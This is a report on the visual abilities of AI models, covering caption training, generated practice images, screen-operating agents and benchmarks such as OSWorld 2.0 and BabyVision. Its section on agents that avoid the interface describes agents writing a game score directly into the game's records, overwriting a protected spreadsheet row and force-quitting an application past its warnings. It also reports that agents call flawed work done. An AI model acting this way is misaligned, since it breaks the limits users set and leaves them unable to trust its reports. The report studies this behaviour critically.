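One COCO caption reads "A black Honda motorcycle parked in front of a garage". It gives the colour, make and place but leaves out which way the motorcycle faces, how far it is from the door and how many windows the garage has, because a person looking at the photograph can see all that. People write captions to add to a picture or sum it up, but a model that learns from captions needs them to repeat what the picture shows.

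Lavoie and colleagues found that models can learn to ignore most of a long caption, so longer captions may not solve the problem. They studied Long-CLIP, a version of CLIP that other researchers had trained further on ShareGPT4V's 1.2 million long captions. Nearly all long captions, whether people or AI models write them, open with a sentence that sums up the picture and then go into detail.

Long-CLIP had to find the picture that matched a caption among the 5,000 in DOCCI, a collection whose captions average 142 tokens. Swapping the first and fourth sentences of each caption lowered its accuracy by 9.7 points, although the content was the same. Removing the first sentence lowered it by 17.1 points. On average, the model rated a picture as more similar to the summary sentence alone (0.320) than to the whole caption (0.308).

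Contrastive training could cause this because one summary sentence is usually enough to tell the right caption from the others in the batch, so training does little to reward attention to the rest. Models also show this habit before they are trained on long captions. When the researchers swapped just the first two sentences of each caption, accuracy fell in all four ordinary models they tested, including a drop of 8.5 points in SigLIP 2.

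Lavoie and colleagues corrected this without new data. They trained on each picture with both its full caption and an altered version. They made the altered version by dropping the summary, picking some of the remaining sentences at random and putting blank tokens in front, so that useful words appeared at every position. The table shows how often the smaller of their two models found the right picture.

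| Model | Short captions (COCO) | Long captions (Urban1k) | Long captions (DOCCI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 32.7% | 53.4% | 57.1% |
| Long-CLIP | 40.4% | 79.5% | 71.4% |
| Long-CLIP, trained for longer | 40.6% | 82.7% | 75.2% |
| Second caption without the summary | 42.2% | 92.6% | 80.9% |
| Full method | 43.0% | 93.0% | 79.7% |

Dropping one sentence from the second caption raised scores by 9.9 points on Urban1k and 5.7 on DOCCI, with the same images and the same amount of training. The data already contained the detail, but the original training method had not required the model to use it.

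However, the gains are in matching captions to pictures, and much of the improvement may be in CLIP's text encoder, which multimodal models normally discard, keeping only the image encoder. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a multimodal model built on the corrected version would see better.

In a more direct test of question answering, Tong and colleagues compared ordinary web captions with captions that an AI model had rewritten for the same collection. The model trained on the rewritten captions answered questions about images better, but it was slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, probably because the rewritten captions are less like it.

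A further experiment measured how much the text near a picture depends on the picture at all. In October 2026, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Seeing*, trained pairs of models on identical text. One model in each pair saw the images. The other received the same blank token in place of every visual token. They then compared the losses on the text that accompanied images:

Gap = (L(blank) − L(image)) / L(image)

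At the smallest amount of compute, the model without images had a loss 3.4% higher than the model with them, and at 24 times as much compute the gap was 8.1%. Most words near a web picture can evidently be predicted from the other words, so training only weakly pushes the model to use the picture. Some of that text may have nothing to do with the picture, since the data included whole documents containing images. But the gap grew by a factor of about 1.8 for every tenfold increase in compute, which suggests that larger models gain more from the same images.

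### Pictures made for the lesson

Developers can generate pictures to fit questions instead of waiting for people to write better captions. In *VisionFoundry*, Zhou, Yin and colleagues (2026) automated this for ten skills, such as judging direction, depth and relative distance. GPT-5.2 wrote a question, its answer and a description of a picture that would show the answer. An image generator from Google drew the picture, and Gemini 3 Pro checked that it matched the answer. If it didn't, the system could try a small edit, and it discarded pictures that still failed.

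The researchers kept 1,000 questions for each skill and trained three open models on the resulting 10,000 in a single pass. The table shows accuracy before and after training.

| Test | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | MiMo-VL-7B | Llama 3.2 11B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMVP, both pictures of a pair right | 35.3 → 42.0 | 43.3 → 57.3 | 42.7 → 46.7 |
| CV-Bench, 3D questions | 66.0 → 76.5 | 72.3 → 83.7 | 74.4 → 75.3 |
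| BLINK | 48.1 → 47.9 | 58.9 → 58.7 | 34.3 → 35.5 |
| Reading text (OCRBench) | 82.7 → 82.4 | 83.3 → 82.9 | 75.4 → 75.2 |
| General questions (MMBench) | 75.8 → 76.1 | 50.5 → 81.6 | 66.6 → 73.8 |

Training on just 10,000 pictures raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score by 6.7 points on MMVP and 10.5 points on the 3D questions. Scores on the perception tests also tended to rise as the researchers increased the number of examples from 500 to 10,000. This is good evidence that these models lacked practice at particular skills, which they had not gained from the billions of captioned photographs they had already seen.

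MiMo-VL's results need more caution. Its score on general questions rose by 31 points, and it is unlikely to have learned that much from 10,000 questions about direction and depth. The training may have taught it to give short answers in the form the tests expect, which would also have helped it on the perception tests. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's general scores barely changed, so its gains on the perception tests are more likely to come from seeing better.

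The gains were also narrow. Reading text didn't improve in any of the three models, and BLINK scores improved only slightly in one.

Generated pictures work as training data only when the generator can draw the scene and the checker can verify it. Verification would be a serious problem for counting, which was not among the ten skills, because a checker that miscounts crowded pictures can't confirm that one contains 106 rings. Programs that draw shapes directly avoid this problem. The program behind ActiveVision, for example, records the right answer while it draws the tangle, so it could produce unlimited labelled examples. But drawn shapes look less like the pictures people send to models than generated pictures do.

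### Recordings of people using software

A model that operates a computer needs to know what is on the screen and what to do next. An ideal training example would contain a goal, a series of screens and the click or keystroke that followed each one. People publish enormous numbers of photographs and documents, but they rarely publish records of their clicks.

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, gave the shortage of training data as one reason to doubt that reliable computer-using agents would arrive by the end of 2026. "We don't have a large pretraining corpus of multimodal computer use data," he wrote. He cited the company Mechanize, which likened the problem to training GPT-4 on only the text available in 1980. Long tasks add to the difficulty, because an agent may have to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether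 it succeeded.

Patel also listed reasons why the shortage might matter less. Text alone may teach a model how the parts of an interface relate to each other. Reinforcement learning may need few examples. Models also write code well enough to build millions of toy applications to practise on. These reasons did not persuade Patel, who had seen no public evidence that models had become less dependent on data. Patel gave a 50% chance that an AI would be able to handle a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028.

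AI companies have since put a great deal of effort into practice environments. Each is a working copy of an application, such as a spreadsheet, with a task and a program that checks the result. The model practises the task through reinforcement learning, and its own attempts become the training data, so nobody has to record a person at work. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes "an entire supply chain of companies" that build environments for web browsing and for financial models in Excel. Companies also pay professionals to produce examples, and OpenAI has hired people from Wall Street to do so.

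Patel took all this spending as a sign of weakness, since people don't have to rehearse every program they use. The environments let developers collect as many attempts as they can afford, but applications and reliable checks are scarce because someone has to build each application and write a check for each task.

An experiment with robots suggests that a model may need few recorded actions if it has been trained on enough video. Tong and colleagues trained models to predict what a robot's camera would show next, given four earlier frames and a movement written as text. They kept the training data at 200 billion tokens and varied the share that came from robot recordings. Performance stopped improving once that share reached about 1%. In a related test, adding ordinary video without actions improved performance more than doubling the number of robot recordings did.

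Combining a modest number of recorded sessions with a lot of screen video may work less well for software than the equivalent approach does for a robot in a corridor. The robot can only move and turn, and its view changes smoothly, while a click can replace the whole screen and does different things in different programs.

General visual training does not seem to substitute for training on screenshots. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find the right element in a screenshot, training on VisionFoundry's images raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score only from 19.4% to 20.2%.

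### Whether pictures teach less than words

The claim that pictures are a poorer teacher than text would hold even if developers had unlimited images. In June 2025 the robotics researcher Sergey Levine, in the newsletter *Learning and Control*, published the essay "Language Models in Plato's Cave", whose subtitle asks why language models succeeded where video models failed. The argument runs roughly as follows:

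1. Predicting the next word of a text and predicting the next frame of a video are similar kinds of training.
2. Language models trained this way learned to solve a wide range of problems, and video models did not.
3. The difference lies in the data. People wrote the text, so predicting it well requires imitating some of the thinking behind it. Predicting a video mainly requires knowing how things look and move.

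In Plato's allegory, prisoners in a cave see only shadows and take them for reality. Levine describes text as the shadow of human thought. Tong and colleagues use the same allegory to argue nearly the opposite. They call text a "lossy compression of reality" and conclude that models should learn directly from the visual world.

A common reply is that video holds far more information than text. *Beyond language inside a hundred trillion token video model* (Midha and Song, 2024) discusses a video model from the company Luma whose training data, measured like text, would amount to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Song is Luma's chief scientist, and the page belongs to an investment firm, so both have an interest in presenting video as promising.

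The number is still plausible. Tong and colleagues took one frame per second from their videos, at 224 by 224 pixels. With patches of 14 by 14 pixels, an hour of video comes to about 920,000 visual tokens, nearly four times as many as the text of *Jane Eyre*. But a model would learn less from an hour of street camera footage than from four novels, because most frames repeat the one before. The reply therefore leaves Levine's question open, since the failure of video models was puzzling because there was so much video.

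A stronger reply is that video models have not failed. The programmer Simon Willison points to a Google DeepMind paper on Veo 3, its video-generating model. The paper predicts that such models will become "general-purpose foundation models for machine vision", as language models did for text. If that happens, the second step of Levine's argument will be out of date for vision, though perhaps not for reasoning in general.

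A rival explanation for the success of text is that language mirrors the structure of reality, so a model that learns to predict text also learns a model of the world. The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* describes this view. Text would then teach a lot because it is a condensed description of the world, whether or not it also records thinking.

The paired models in the October experiment with blank images differed only in whether they saw the pictures. They predicted ordinary text almost equally well, with losses within 0.13% of each other, and their average scores on 15 text benchmarks were about the same. In the largest model, however, seeing the pictures brought lasting gains on some spatial questions asked entirely in words, such as finding a location or planning a route. Gains in geometry and physical common sense were less consistent.

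This fits Levine's claim as far as general ability goes, since tens of billions of tokens of image data added little to what training on text had already provided. But it doesn't explain why models see badly. Text about counting can't show a model what 106 rings look like, so images are the only source from which models can learn perception.

### Telling a data shortage from a design fault

Some gaps have closed with no new visual information, so a shortage of it can't have caused them. Qwen3-VL-8B recovered most of its loss on printed word problems when researchers asked it to think step by step. Other kinds of data can also substitute for visual data. Tong and colleagues trained one model on 100 billion tokens of questions about images, and others on 20 billion tokens of such questions plus 80 billion tokens of captioned images, unlabelled video or plain text. The mixed models all did better.

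The way small children learn also suggests that seeing doesn't require billions of captioned photographs. In *BabyVLM-V2*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model from scratch on 478 hours of recordings of what infants see and hear, from which they extracted about 768,000 pairs of an image and something a person said. The model beat GPT-4o on some of ten tasks adapted from a standard set of tests for young children. GPT-4o is a 2024 model and the tasks resemble the training material, so the result is weak evidence about how the small model would compare with current models on harder pictures. But it does show that a small amount of suitable data can be enough for simple visual skills.

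Researchers would have to vary both the training data and the model's design to tell which one is holding back a skill. If the model lacks data, it should keep improving as it trains on more examples of that skill, while a copy trained for just as long on other material should not. If the design is at fault, scores should level off well below human performance, and a different design should do better on the same examples.

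Design and data can also substitute for each other. In experiments by Brown and colleagues, models without a vision encoder needed about three times as much compute to match models with one. A weaker design may therefore look like a shortage of data until the model gets the extra training.

ActiveVision's ropes would suit such a test, because a program can draw as many tangles as the researchers want. They could train two designs on a thousand, a hundred thousand and ten million drawn tangles, then test both on photographs of real ropes. If both approached the 96.1% that people scored on ActiveVision, the problem had been a lack of practice. If both stayed at the same low score, the cause would probably be something the two designs share, such as cutting images into patches. If they did well on the drawings but failed on the photographs, they would have learned only the program's style of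 drawing. Training on swapped pictures seems to have taught a similarly narrow skill.

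## Reading and operating computer screens

An AI agent that operates a computer receives each screenshot as visual tokens, just as it would a photograph, but screens leave much less room for error. The text is small, and a spreadsheet cell of the usual size, about 64 by 20 pixels, fills roughly 1/1,600 of a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel screen. Blur that would still let a model recognise a dog can make a number useless by obscuring one digit.

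Operating a screen also requires exact positions. "On the left" may be a good enough answer to a question about a photograph, but to click on a cell, an agent must give a point, and a point 20 pixels too low lands in the next row.

The screen can also change between screenshots. A page may finish loading, a message may arrive or a pop-up may move, but the agent has only its latest screenshot to work from.

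An agent operating a computer takes a screenshot, chooses a click or some keystrokes, carries them out and takes another screenshot, often hundreds of times in one task. Misreading a screen can therefore cause a series of errors, rather than the single wrong answer that comes from misreading a photograph. For example, an agent that misreads an invoice may enter the wrong amount, and every total that depends on it will be wrong too.

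### Four ways to take in a screen

Agents do not always have to work from pixels. A small spreadsheet edit from Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) is a good way to compare the alternatives. The agent must fill in the June total in cell C5 and save the file.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Item | May | June |
| 2 | Paper | 120 | 130 |
| 3 | Ink | 48 | 52 |
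| 4 | Tape | 16 | 18 |
| 5 | Total | 184 | |

With a screenshot, the agent reads 130, 52 and 18 from the pixels, adds them up and estimates where column C meets row 5. In the example, it clicks at (210, 237), types 200 and presses Enter. Another screenshot would show whether the number is in the right cell and whether the file has saved. This method works with any program a person can use. But if the agent reads 18 as 16, it types 198, and nothing on the screen looks wrong. Typing the formula =SUM(C2:C4) would avoid that mistake, though the agent would still have to find the right cells.

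An accessibility tree is a structured text description of the screen that software provides for screen readers. In the tree, the agent might find an entry for C4 with the value 18 and an empty entry for C5, and it could select C5 by its label without giving coordinates. The numbers arrive as text, so the agent cannot misread a blurred digit. However, the tree's quality depends on how well the program's developers described the screen, and it usually leaves out purely visual content, such as the path of a line in a drawing.

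The page source is the code from which a browser builds a web page. An agent cannot read the worksheet's grid from it, because Excel for the web draws much of its interface on a canvas, an area that a program paints like a picture. If the worksheet were an ordinary web table, the source would contain the three numbers as text.

An agent with access to the file can ignore the screen and run a short program:

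```python
from openpyxl import load_workbook
book = load_workbook("Supplies.xlsx")
sheet = book.active
sheet["C5"] = sum(sheet[f"C{row}"].value for row in range(2, 5))
book.save("Supplies.xlsx")
```

When an agent uses a program to work on a spreadsheet file instead of operating the screen, the program reads the numbers exactly and cannot click on the wrong cell. However, it does not show the agent how the finished sheet will look, and it works only if the agent can access the file and knows its format.

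Many agents combine these methods. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes a system that clicks and types on a desktop and also runs commands directly on the same machine. Even an agent that has only a mouse and keyboard can open a terminal window and type a program into it.

### Pointing at the right place

Finding C5 in a screenshot is an example of grounding, which means linking a description to a place in an image. A pointing test measures it by itself. Each question consists of a screenshot, an instruction and a box that a person has drawn around the target. The model gives a point (x, y), and the answer is correct if the point falls inside the box:

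x₁ ≤ x ≤ x₂ and y₁ ≤ y ≤ y₂

Here (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) are opposite corners of the box. The score is the share of correct answers, so a click that misses by two pixels counts the same as one that misses by a thousand.

*Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for GUI Grounding via Region Consistency* (2025) describes the best-known family of these tests. ScreenSpot has 1,272 instructions for more than 600 screenshots of phones, websites and desktops, and ScreenSpot-v2 corrects its faulty labels. *ScreenSpot-Pro* (April 2025) is much harder. It uses high-resolution screenshots of 23 applications, most of them professional programs for coding, media production, engineering design or scientific analysis. These programs have crowded toolbars and tiny icons.

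The table shows scores on ScreenSpot-Pro. The first three come from *GUI-Spotlight* (2025), which describes a method for training small models to narrow their focus to part of the screen over several steps. The others come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published in September 2026.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 26.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GUI-Spotlight training | 38.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B with GUI-Spotlight training | 52.8% |
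| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.7% |

The 2025 models are small and the 2026 models are large, so the table can't separate progress over time from differences in model size. Even so, the jump of almost 16 points between two OpenAI models from the same year is large. Part of the jump may come from image size limits. Under Claude's standard limit, for example, a 30-pixel icon on a 4K screen shrinks to about 11 pixels.

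If GPT-6 Astra hit 92.7% of its targets in real work and never detected a miss, it would complete ten clicks without an error only 47% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol would do so 7% of the time. Agents do much better in practice because most buttons are larger than the icons in ScreenSpot-Pro and the next screenshot usually shows when a click has missed.

### Office work from screenshots alone

Artificial Analysis tested whether this is enough for ordinary office work. Its study, published in December 2026, has 52 tasks in Excel, Word and PowerPoint for the web. In each task, the agent gets a short brief and files to edit. It can take screenshots, click, type and scroll, but it gets no text from inside the document, no accessibility tree and no direct access to the files. Most tasks allow 120 turns. A program checks the saved files item by item and gives partial credit.

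GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98%, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 97%. The researchers tried to make the tasks harder, for example by removing shortcuts and adding more of whatever had caused failures, but they found no fair way to separate the top models on browser use. They published the results as a finding instead of launching a benchmark.

Two tasks, Memorial Cards and Music Charts, require the agent to follow a drawn line. They account for all the points that Claude Opus 5.5 lost, more than 90% of those that GPT-6 Astra lost, and more than 80% of those that Terra and Sol lost. On the other 50 tasks, all four models scored between 99.5% and 100%. The two tasks are worth 3.8% of the total, so Claude Opus 5.5 must have earned only about half the points on them. Models also failed most persistently at line tracing on ActiveVision, the benchmark of tangled ropes, so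 the weakness is not confined to puzzles.

In the seven models whose lost points the researchers examined, reading errors caused between 48% and 100% of each model's losses. Five of the models, including the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, lost nothing to mistakes in clicking, typing or saving. On these tasks, models have largely mastered the pointing that ScreenSpot-Pro measures, and most of the remaining errors are misreadings.

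In 349 (87%) of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent reported the work as done and mentioned no limitations. This is not necessarily dishonest, since an agent that misreads 18 as 16 may not detect the error in its total. Still, users cannot rely on the report to find the faulty files. Running the task again helps only partly, because for four models, 29% to 54% of the lost points came from items that the model got wrong on every attempt.

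To measure the effect of working through the screen, the researchers repeated the tasks with the same briefs and files, but gave the models tools to run code and view images instead of a browser. The top models scored 2 to 3 points higher, which puts them close to 100%, so they must also have succeeded in most attempts at the two drawn-line tasks. One likely reason is that an Office file stores a line as coordinates, which a program can read exactly. An attempt by Terra cost $0.087 with code and $0.17 in the browser, and an attempt by Claude Opus 5.5 cost $0.94 with code and $2.90 in the browser.

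The study's title calls this kind of work solved, which is fair for short tasks in programs that wait for the user, but the study does not establish how well agents do on longer work. Artificial Analysis also built 25 banking tasks with a median of 10 source files each and a limit of 350 to 900 turns. On these tasks, using code cost about 80% less than using the browser with Terra and about 90% less with GPT-6 Luna.

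### OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0

OSWorld, from 2024, is the most widely used test of complete computer tasks. It has 369 tasks on a working Linux desktop, such as changing a setting or editing a document, and a program checks the state of the computer at the end. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the tasks and found them generally relevant to real work, although the tasks use free programs such as LibreOffice where most people would use Microsoft Office. In the original study, people completed 72.36% of the tasks and the best model completed 12.24%, according to *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026).

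Two years later, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of OSWorld, according to *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). In August 2026, a Hangzhou company's agent ranked first on the OSWorld leaderboard with 90.2%, according to *中国智能体登顶OSWorld 90.2%成功率拿下双项冠军* (赵, 2026).

These tasks take a person about two minutes, so Yuan and colleagues, who include developers of the original test, built a harder test. OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, has 108 workflows with a median time of about 1.6 hours for a skilled person. In one, the agent has to claim back the cost of a conference trip. It reads the reimbursement rules in one program, finds the receipts in an email inbox and checks them against a bank account. It then looks up the employee's number in an old claim, the only place on the computer where it appears, and fills in a long form. One agent took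 493 steps and earned 76% of the points. It submitted the claim but made an error in the location for the daily allowance and left out some of the required images.

Tasks have an average of 27 checkpoints each. The partial score gives credit for each checkpoint the agent satisfies, but a task counts as completed only if the agent satisfies them all. The table shows the main results with a limit of 500 steps.

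| Model | Tasks completed | Partial score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | about $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | about $34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | about $26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | about $22 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% | about $7 |

Newer models do considerably better. In September, OpenAI reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, 70.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These are partial scores on a later release, limited to tasks that work without internet access, so they are roughly comparable to the 54.8%, not the 20.6%. OpenAI did not report how many tasks the models completed, and a model can earn a high partial score while completing few tasks. For example, an agent with an independent 95% chance of satisfying each of a task's 27 checkpoints would complete only a quarter of such tasks.

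### Seeing or keeping track

Yuan and colleagues attribute the low scores on OSWorld 2.0 more to the length and complexity of the tasks than to agents misreading screens. They conclude that agents rarely have trouble with basic control of the interface, and instead forget constraints, miss messages that arrive during the work, guess when they should ask the user, and skip checks. In one purchasing task, a new chat message overrides an earlier rule while the agent is dealing with another request. One agent left the workbook's structure intact but missed a later approval.

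Completion does fall with the length of the task:

| Expected time for a person | Number of tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 20.0% | 24.0% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 5.0% | 4.8% |
| 163 minutes or more | 17 | 0% | 0% |

But the models completed less than a quarter of even the shortest tasks in OSWorld 2.0, whereas leading agents complete around 80% of tasks in the original OSWorld. Task length alone therefore does not explain most of the drop. The shortest tasks in OSWorld 2.0 also require agents to meet every one of many conditions, and often to find information that the instructions leave out.

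The evidence on seeing is mixed. Yuan and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label the problems in each run from written reports of the run, and people checked the labels. A run could have several labels.

| Problem in the run | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread, missed or misplaced something on the screen | 20% | 46% | 53% | 61% |
| Result plausible but not exactly as required | 85% | 84% | 90% | 95% |
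| Stopped while important work remained | 83% | 80% | 78% | 75% |
| Lost track of the goal or its constraints | 48% | 54% | 42% | 82% |

Trouble with seeing was common, though less common than inexact results and stopping too early. The labels do not show which problem made the agent lose points, and an inexact result may begin with a misread number. GPT-5.5's low figure does not show that it sees better than the others, because it made meaningful use of the visible interface in only 27% of the tasks, compared with 81% for Claude Opus 4.7.

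Another check is to compare tasks that depend heavily on vision with tasks that do not. Yuan and colleagues marked 45 of the 108 tasks as needing precise placement, measurement or visual comparison. Claude Opus 4.7 had a partial score of 43.9% on those and, judging by its overall score, about 53% on the rest. GPT-5.5 scored 51.2% on the visual tasks and about 48% on the rest. If poor vision were the main obstacle, both models should have done much worse on the visual tasks. However, the other 63 tasks also involve reading screens, so this comparison probably understates the effect of poor vision.

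Misreadings also do more harm in longer tasks. An agent that misreads one value in 200 would complete a task that depends on five values without a misreading about 98% of the time, but a task that depends on 100 values only 61% of the time. An error rate too small to matter in the office study could ruin many of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, especially since the agents spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own mistakes.

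A more detailed record of each run would help separate the causes. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 305 tasks with an average of nine subgoals, each of which depends on the ones before. An AI judge decides which subgoals the agent completed, and the most accurate judge agreed with people on 94% of them. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7%, compared with 83.4% on the original OSWorld, although the new tasks use more than twice as many programs on average. The failures included both kinds of problem. Agents made mistakes when clicking, and Claude Opus 5 sometimes continued for more than 50 steps after completing every subgoal.

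For the best models working on screens that stay still, keeping track of a long task seems to be a larger problem than misreading the screen, though misreading becomes a bigger problem as tasks get longer. Researchers could test this directly by giving agents the same workflows with the content of every screen as accurate text.

### Agents that avoid the interface

High scores on these tests may say little about the ability to operate screens if agents get them by other means. Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) makes this argument. The company sells an alternative type of agent, so it has an interest in the conclusion. Its reasoning, from July 2026, comes to three claims:

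1. On tests such as OSWorld 2.0, agents mostly bypass the interface.
2. They do so because they cannot use interfaces as well as people can.
3. This makes them expensive and unreliable, and some work can only be done through the interface.

Three tasks illustrate the first claim. When asked to book a hotel suite, GPT-5.5 read the website's source code, found the internal address the site uses to register bookings, and sent the reservation there instead of filling in the forms. GPT-5.5 and a Claude Opus model bought a train ticket in the same way. When asked to play a browser game, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to write the score it needed directly into the game's records.

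Whether agents work mostly outside the visible interface depends on the model. OSWorld 2.0 reports that GPT-5.5 relied mainly on code, files or internal channels in 77 of the 108 tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 15, relied mainly on the visible interface in 29, and mixed the two in 51. Using code is also not always a bypass, since a person who wants a total in cell C5 will seldom care whether the agent clicked on the cell or ran a program.

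The office study is the strongest evidence against the second claim. Its agents had no code tools, no text from the documents and no way to read the grid from the page source, and the top ones still scored 98%. Current models can therefore operate programs that wait for the user through the interface alone. Code is still the better choice when it is available, since it cost a third to half as much and led to fewer mistakes. That also weakens the third claim, at least for work on files. Finding a website's hidden booking address takes far more effort than opening a spreadsheet, and the office study did not measure the cost of finding one.

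Bypassing the interface carries risks that a final score may not reflect. In the purchasing task, GPT-5.5 edited the workbook's underlying code directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it. In another task, an agent repeatedly force-quit LibreOffice and ignored its warnings about recovering documents. An interface often has safeguards, such as locked cells and confirmation messages, that do not stop a program working underneath it.

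Steelman Labs' second claim is strongest for screens that move. One hotel-booking site in OSWorld 2.0 shows a pop-up that drifts across the page. The close button is easy to see in a screenshot, but it has moved by the time the agent decides to click it. Realtime-Bench, which Clark (2026) describes in *Import AI 479*, has 50 time-sensitive games and web tasks, such as buying a ticket before the sale closes. GPT-6 Astra passed 36% at normal speed, the highest score of any model. When the researchers stopped the clock while models were thinking, those with high reasoning settings passed about 70% to 80%. Most of the failures at normal speed therefore came from slowness, which sharper images or better memory for long tasks would not fix.

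## How fast visual ability has improved

The best agents' scores on OSWorld rose from 12% to about 90% in two years. Gains like that don't prove that vision is catching up with language, because language can improve just as fast. If a model's accuracy rises from 50% to 70% on image questions and from 70% to 90% on text questions, its vision is still 20 points behind.

Measuring improvement requires a test that stays the same while the models change. Judging whether vision is catching up with text also requires text results from the same months.

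### BabyVision from January to August 2026

BabyVision, the set of puzzles that test visual skills from early childhood, is useful for tracking progress because it has a human score and results for several generations of models. Its 388 questions, each with its own picture, fall into 22 types, such as counting identical patterns, matching an object to its shadow and following lines. About two thirds of the questions require the model to supply an answer instead of choosing from options.

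Chen and colleagues chose about 100 example pictures using children's textbooks and standard tests of visual development, then searched the internet for similar ones. They started with roughly 4,000 candidates and kept only the questions on which two experts independently agreed. They did not select for questions that models got wrong.

The best model in January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%, while adults averaged 94.1%. In a smaller pilot study, it was roughly 20% behind six-year-olds. On puzzles about connecting lines, it scored 13.2%, against 89.5% for adults.

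The table shows how four developers' models have changed since. The earlier scores come from Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5*, published in February, which repeats Chen and colleagues' figure for Gemini 3 Pro. The later scores come from Alibaba's 3 August release post for Qwen 3.8 Max, which Tabbit's *Qwen3.8 Max* (2026) reproduces in English.

| Developer | Earlier model | Score | Later model | Score | Later model with code |
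|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen3.5 | 43.3% | Qwen 3.8 Max | 82.0% | 91.3% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 34.4% | GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.5% | 88.9% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 49.7% | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.9% | 68.3% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 14.2% | Claude Fable 5 | 42.5% | 90.5% |

The best score without code rose from 49.7% to 82.0% in seven months. As a share of the distance to adults, that is

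(82.0 − 49.7) / (94.1 − 49.7) = 73%

The remaining gap looks larger when measured by error rate, because Qwen 3.8 Max misses 18.0% of the questions, about three times the 5.9% that adults miss.

The last column shows the models' scores when they could also write and run programs to analyse the picture. Code more than doubled Claude Fable 5's score, as it had on ActiveVision's comparison tasks, and brought three of the four models within 2.4 points of each other. With code, the best models score nearly as high as adults, which is the relevant result for someone who only wants correct answers. The scores without code better reflect how well the models see, and on those the same three models are almost 40 points apart.

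### Better sight or more practice at puzzles

Part of the rise in BabyVision scores probably reflects practice on this kind of puzzle. Alibaba's Qwen team released two open models of the same size less than four months apart, Qwen3.6-27B in April and Qwen3.8-27B in August, according to its release notes. The newer model's card shows the BabyVision score rising from 28.9% to 65.7% between the two. The score on RealWorldQA, which asks about ordinary photographs, rose from 84.1% to 85.9%, and the score on ERQA, which tests the kind of visual judgement a robot needs, rose from 62.5% to 65.5%. A general improvement in sight should have raised those two scores more, especially on ERQA, where there was plenty of room to improve.

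Practice material is easy to collect. Chen and colleagues gathered 1,400 training examples in much the same way as the test questions, to study how training affects the score. A test that publicises a weakness also gives every developer a reason to train on it. This may have happened with the counting questions in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, which use altered pictures of animals and logos. The leading models of 2025 averaged 17% on those questions. In Alibaba's August results, Qwen3.7-Plus scored 36.6% on the test and Qwen 3.8 Max scored 88.3%.

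Targeted practice can still teach a real skill, and there is some evidence that it did for Qwen 3.8 Max. HumanSightBench came out in November, three months after the model, so Alibaba could not have trained on it. Qwen 3.8 Max solved 80.0% of the benchmark's line-tracing questions, compared with 28.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 22.9% of the counting questions. It seems to have learned some visual skills well enough to use them on unfamiliar pictures, and others hardly at all.

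### Finding objects in photographs

Roboflow's tests of object detection show an even larger jump between two models, and also how easily a trend line can go wrong. In July 2026, Skalski reported that GPT-5.5 scored 13.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol 46.2. The measure is mAP@50, short for mean average precision at 50% overlap. The model has to draw a box around every object of a given kind, and a box counts as correct only if it overlaps the true box enough:

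overlap = area inside both boxes / area inside either box ≥ 0.5

If the true box is 100 pixels square and the model's box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right, the overlap is 8,000 / 12,000, or 0.67, and the box counts as correct. If it is 40 pixels too far, the overlap is 0.43 and the box counts as wrong. The final score falls when the model misses objects and when it draws boxes that match nothing.

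Part of the difficulty is that a multimodal model has to write each box as coordinates. GPT-5.6 scored around 15 points lower when asked for them in the wrong format. If GPT-5.5 was also tested with a format that did not suit it, that accounts for part of the 32-point jump. Counting, which needs no coordinates, improved much less, from 64.9% to 73.0%.

Roboflow's *Vision Evals* (2026), updated on 10 November, puts GPT-6.1 Terra first on object detection with 84.7. This score should not be combined with Skalski's July figures, 13.8 and 46.2, to measure progress over those months. Both tests use mAP@50, but the July figures came from a benchmark that Roboflow had not yet released, and neither figure appears among the detection scores of the 68 models in the November table. Roboflow may have changed the images or prompts, or dropped or retested the models. The July comparison does show a large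 improvement from one OpenAI model to the next, and the November table shows how current models compare.

In the November results, leading models handled ordinary versions of these tasks well. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 90.1% on counting and 87.2% on reading text, and Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro named every object correctly in the identification task.

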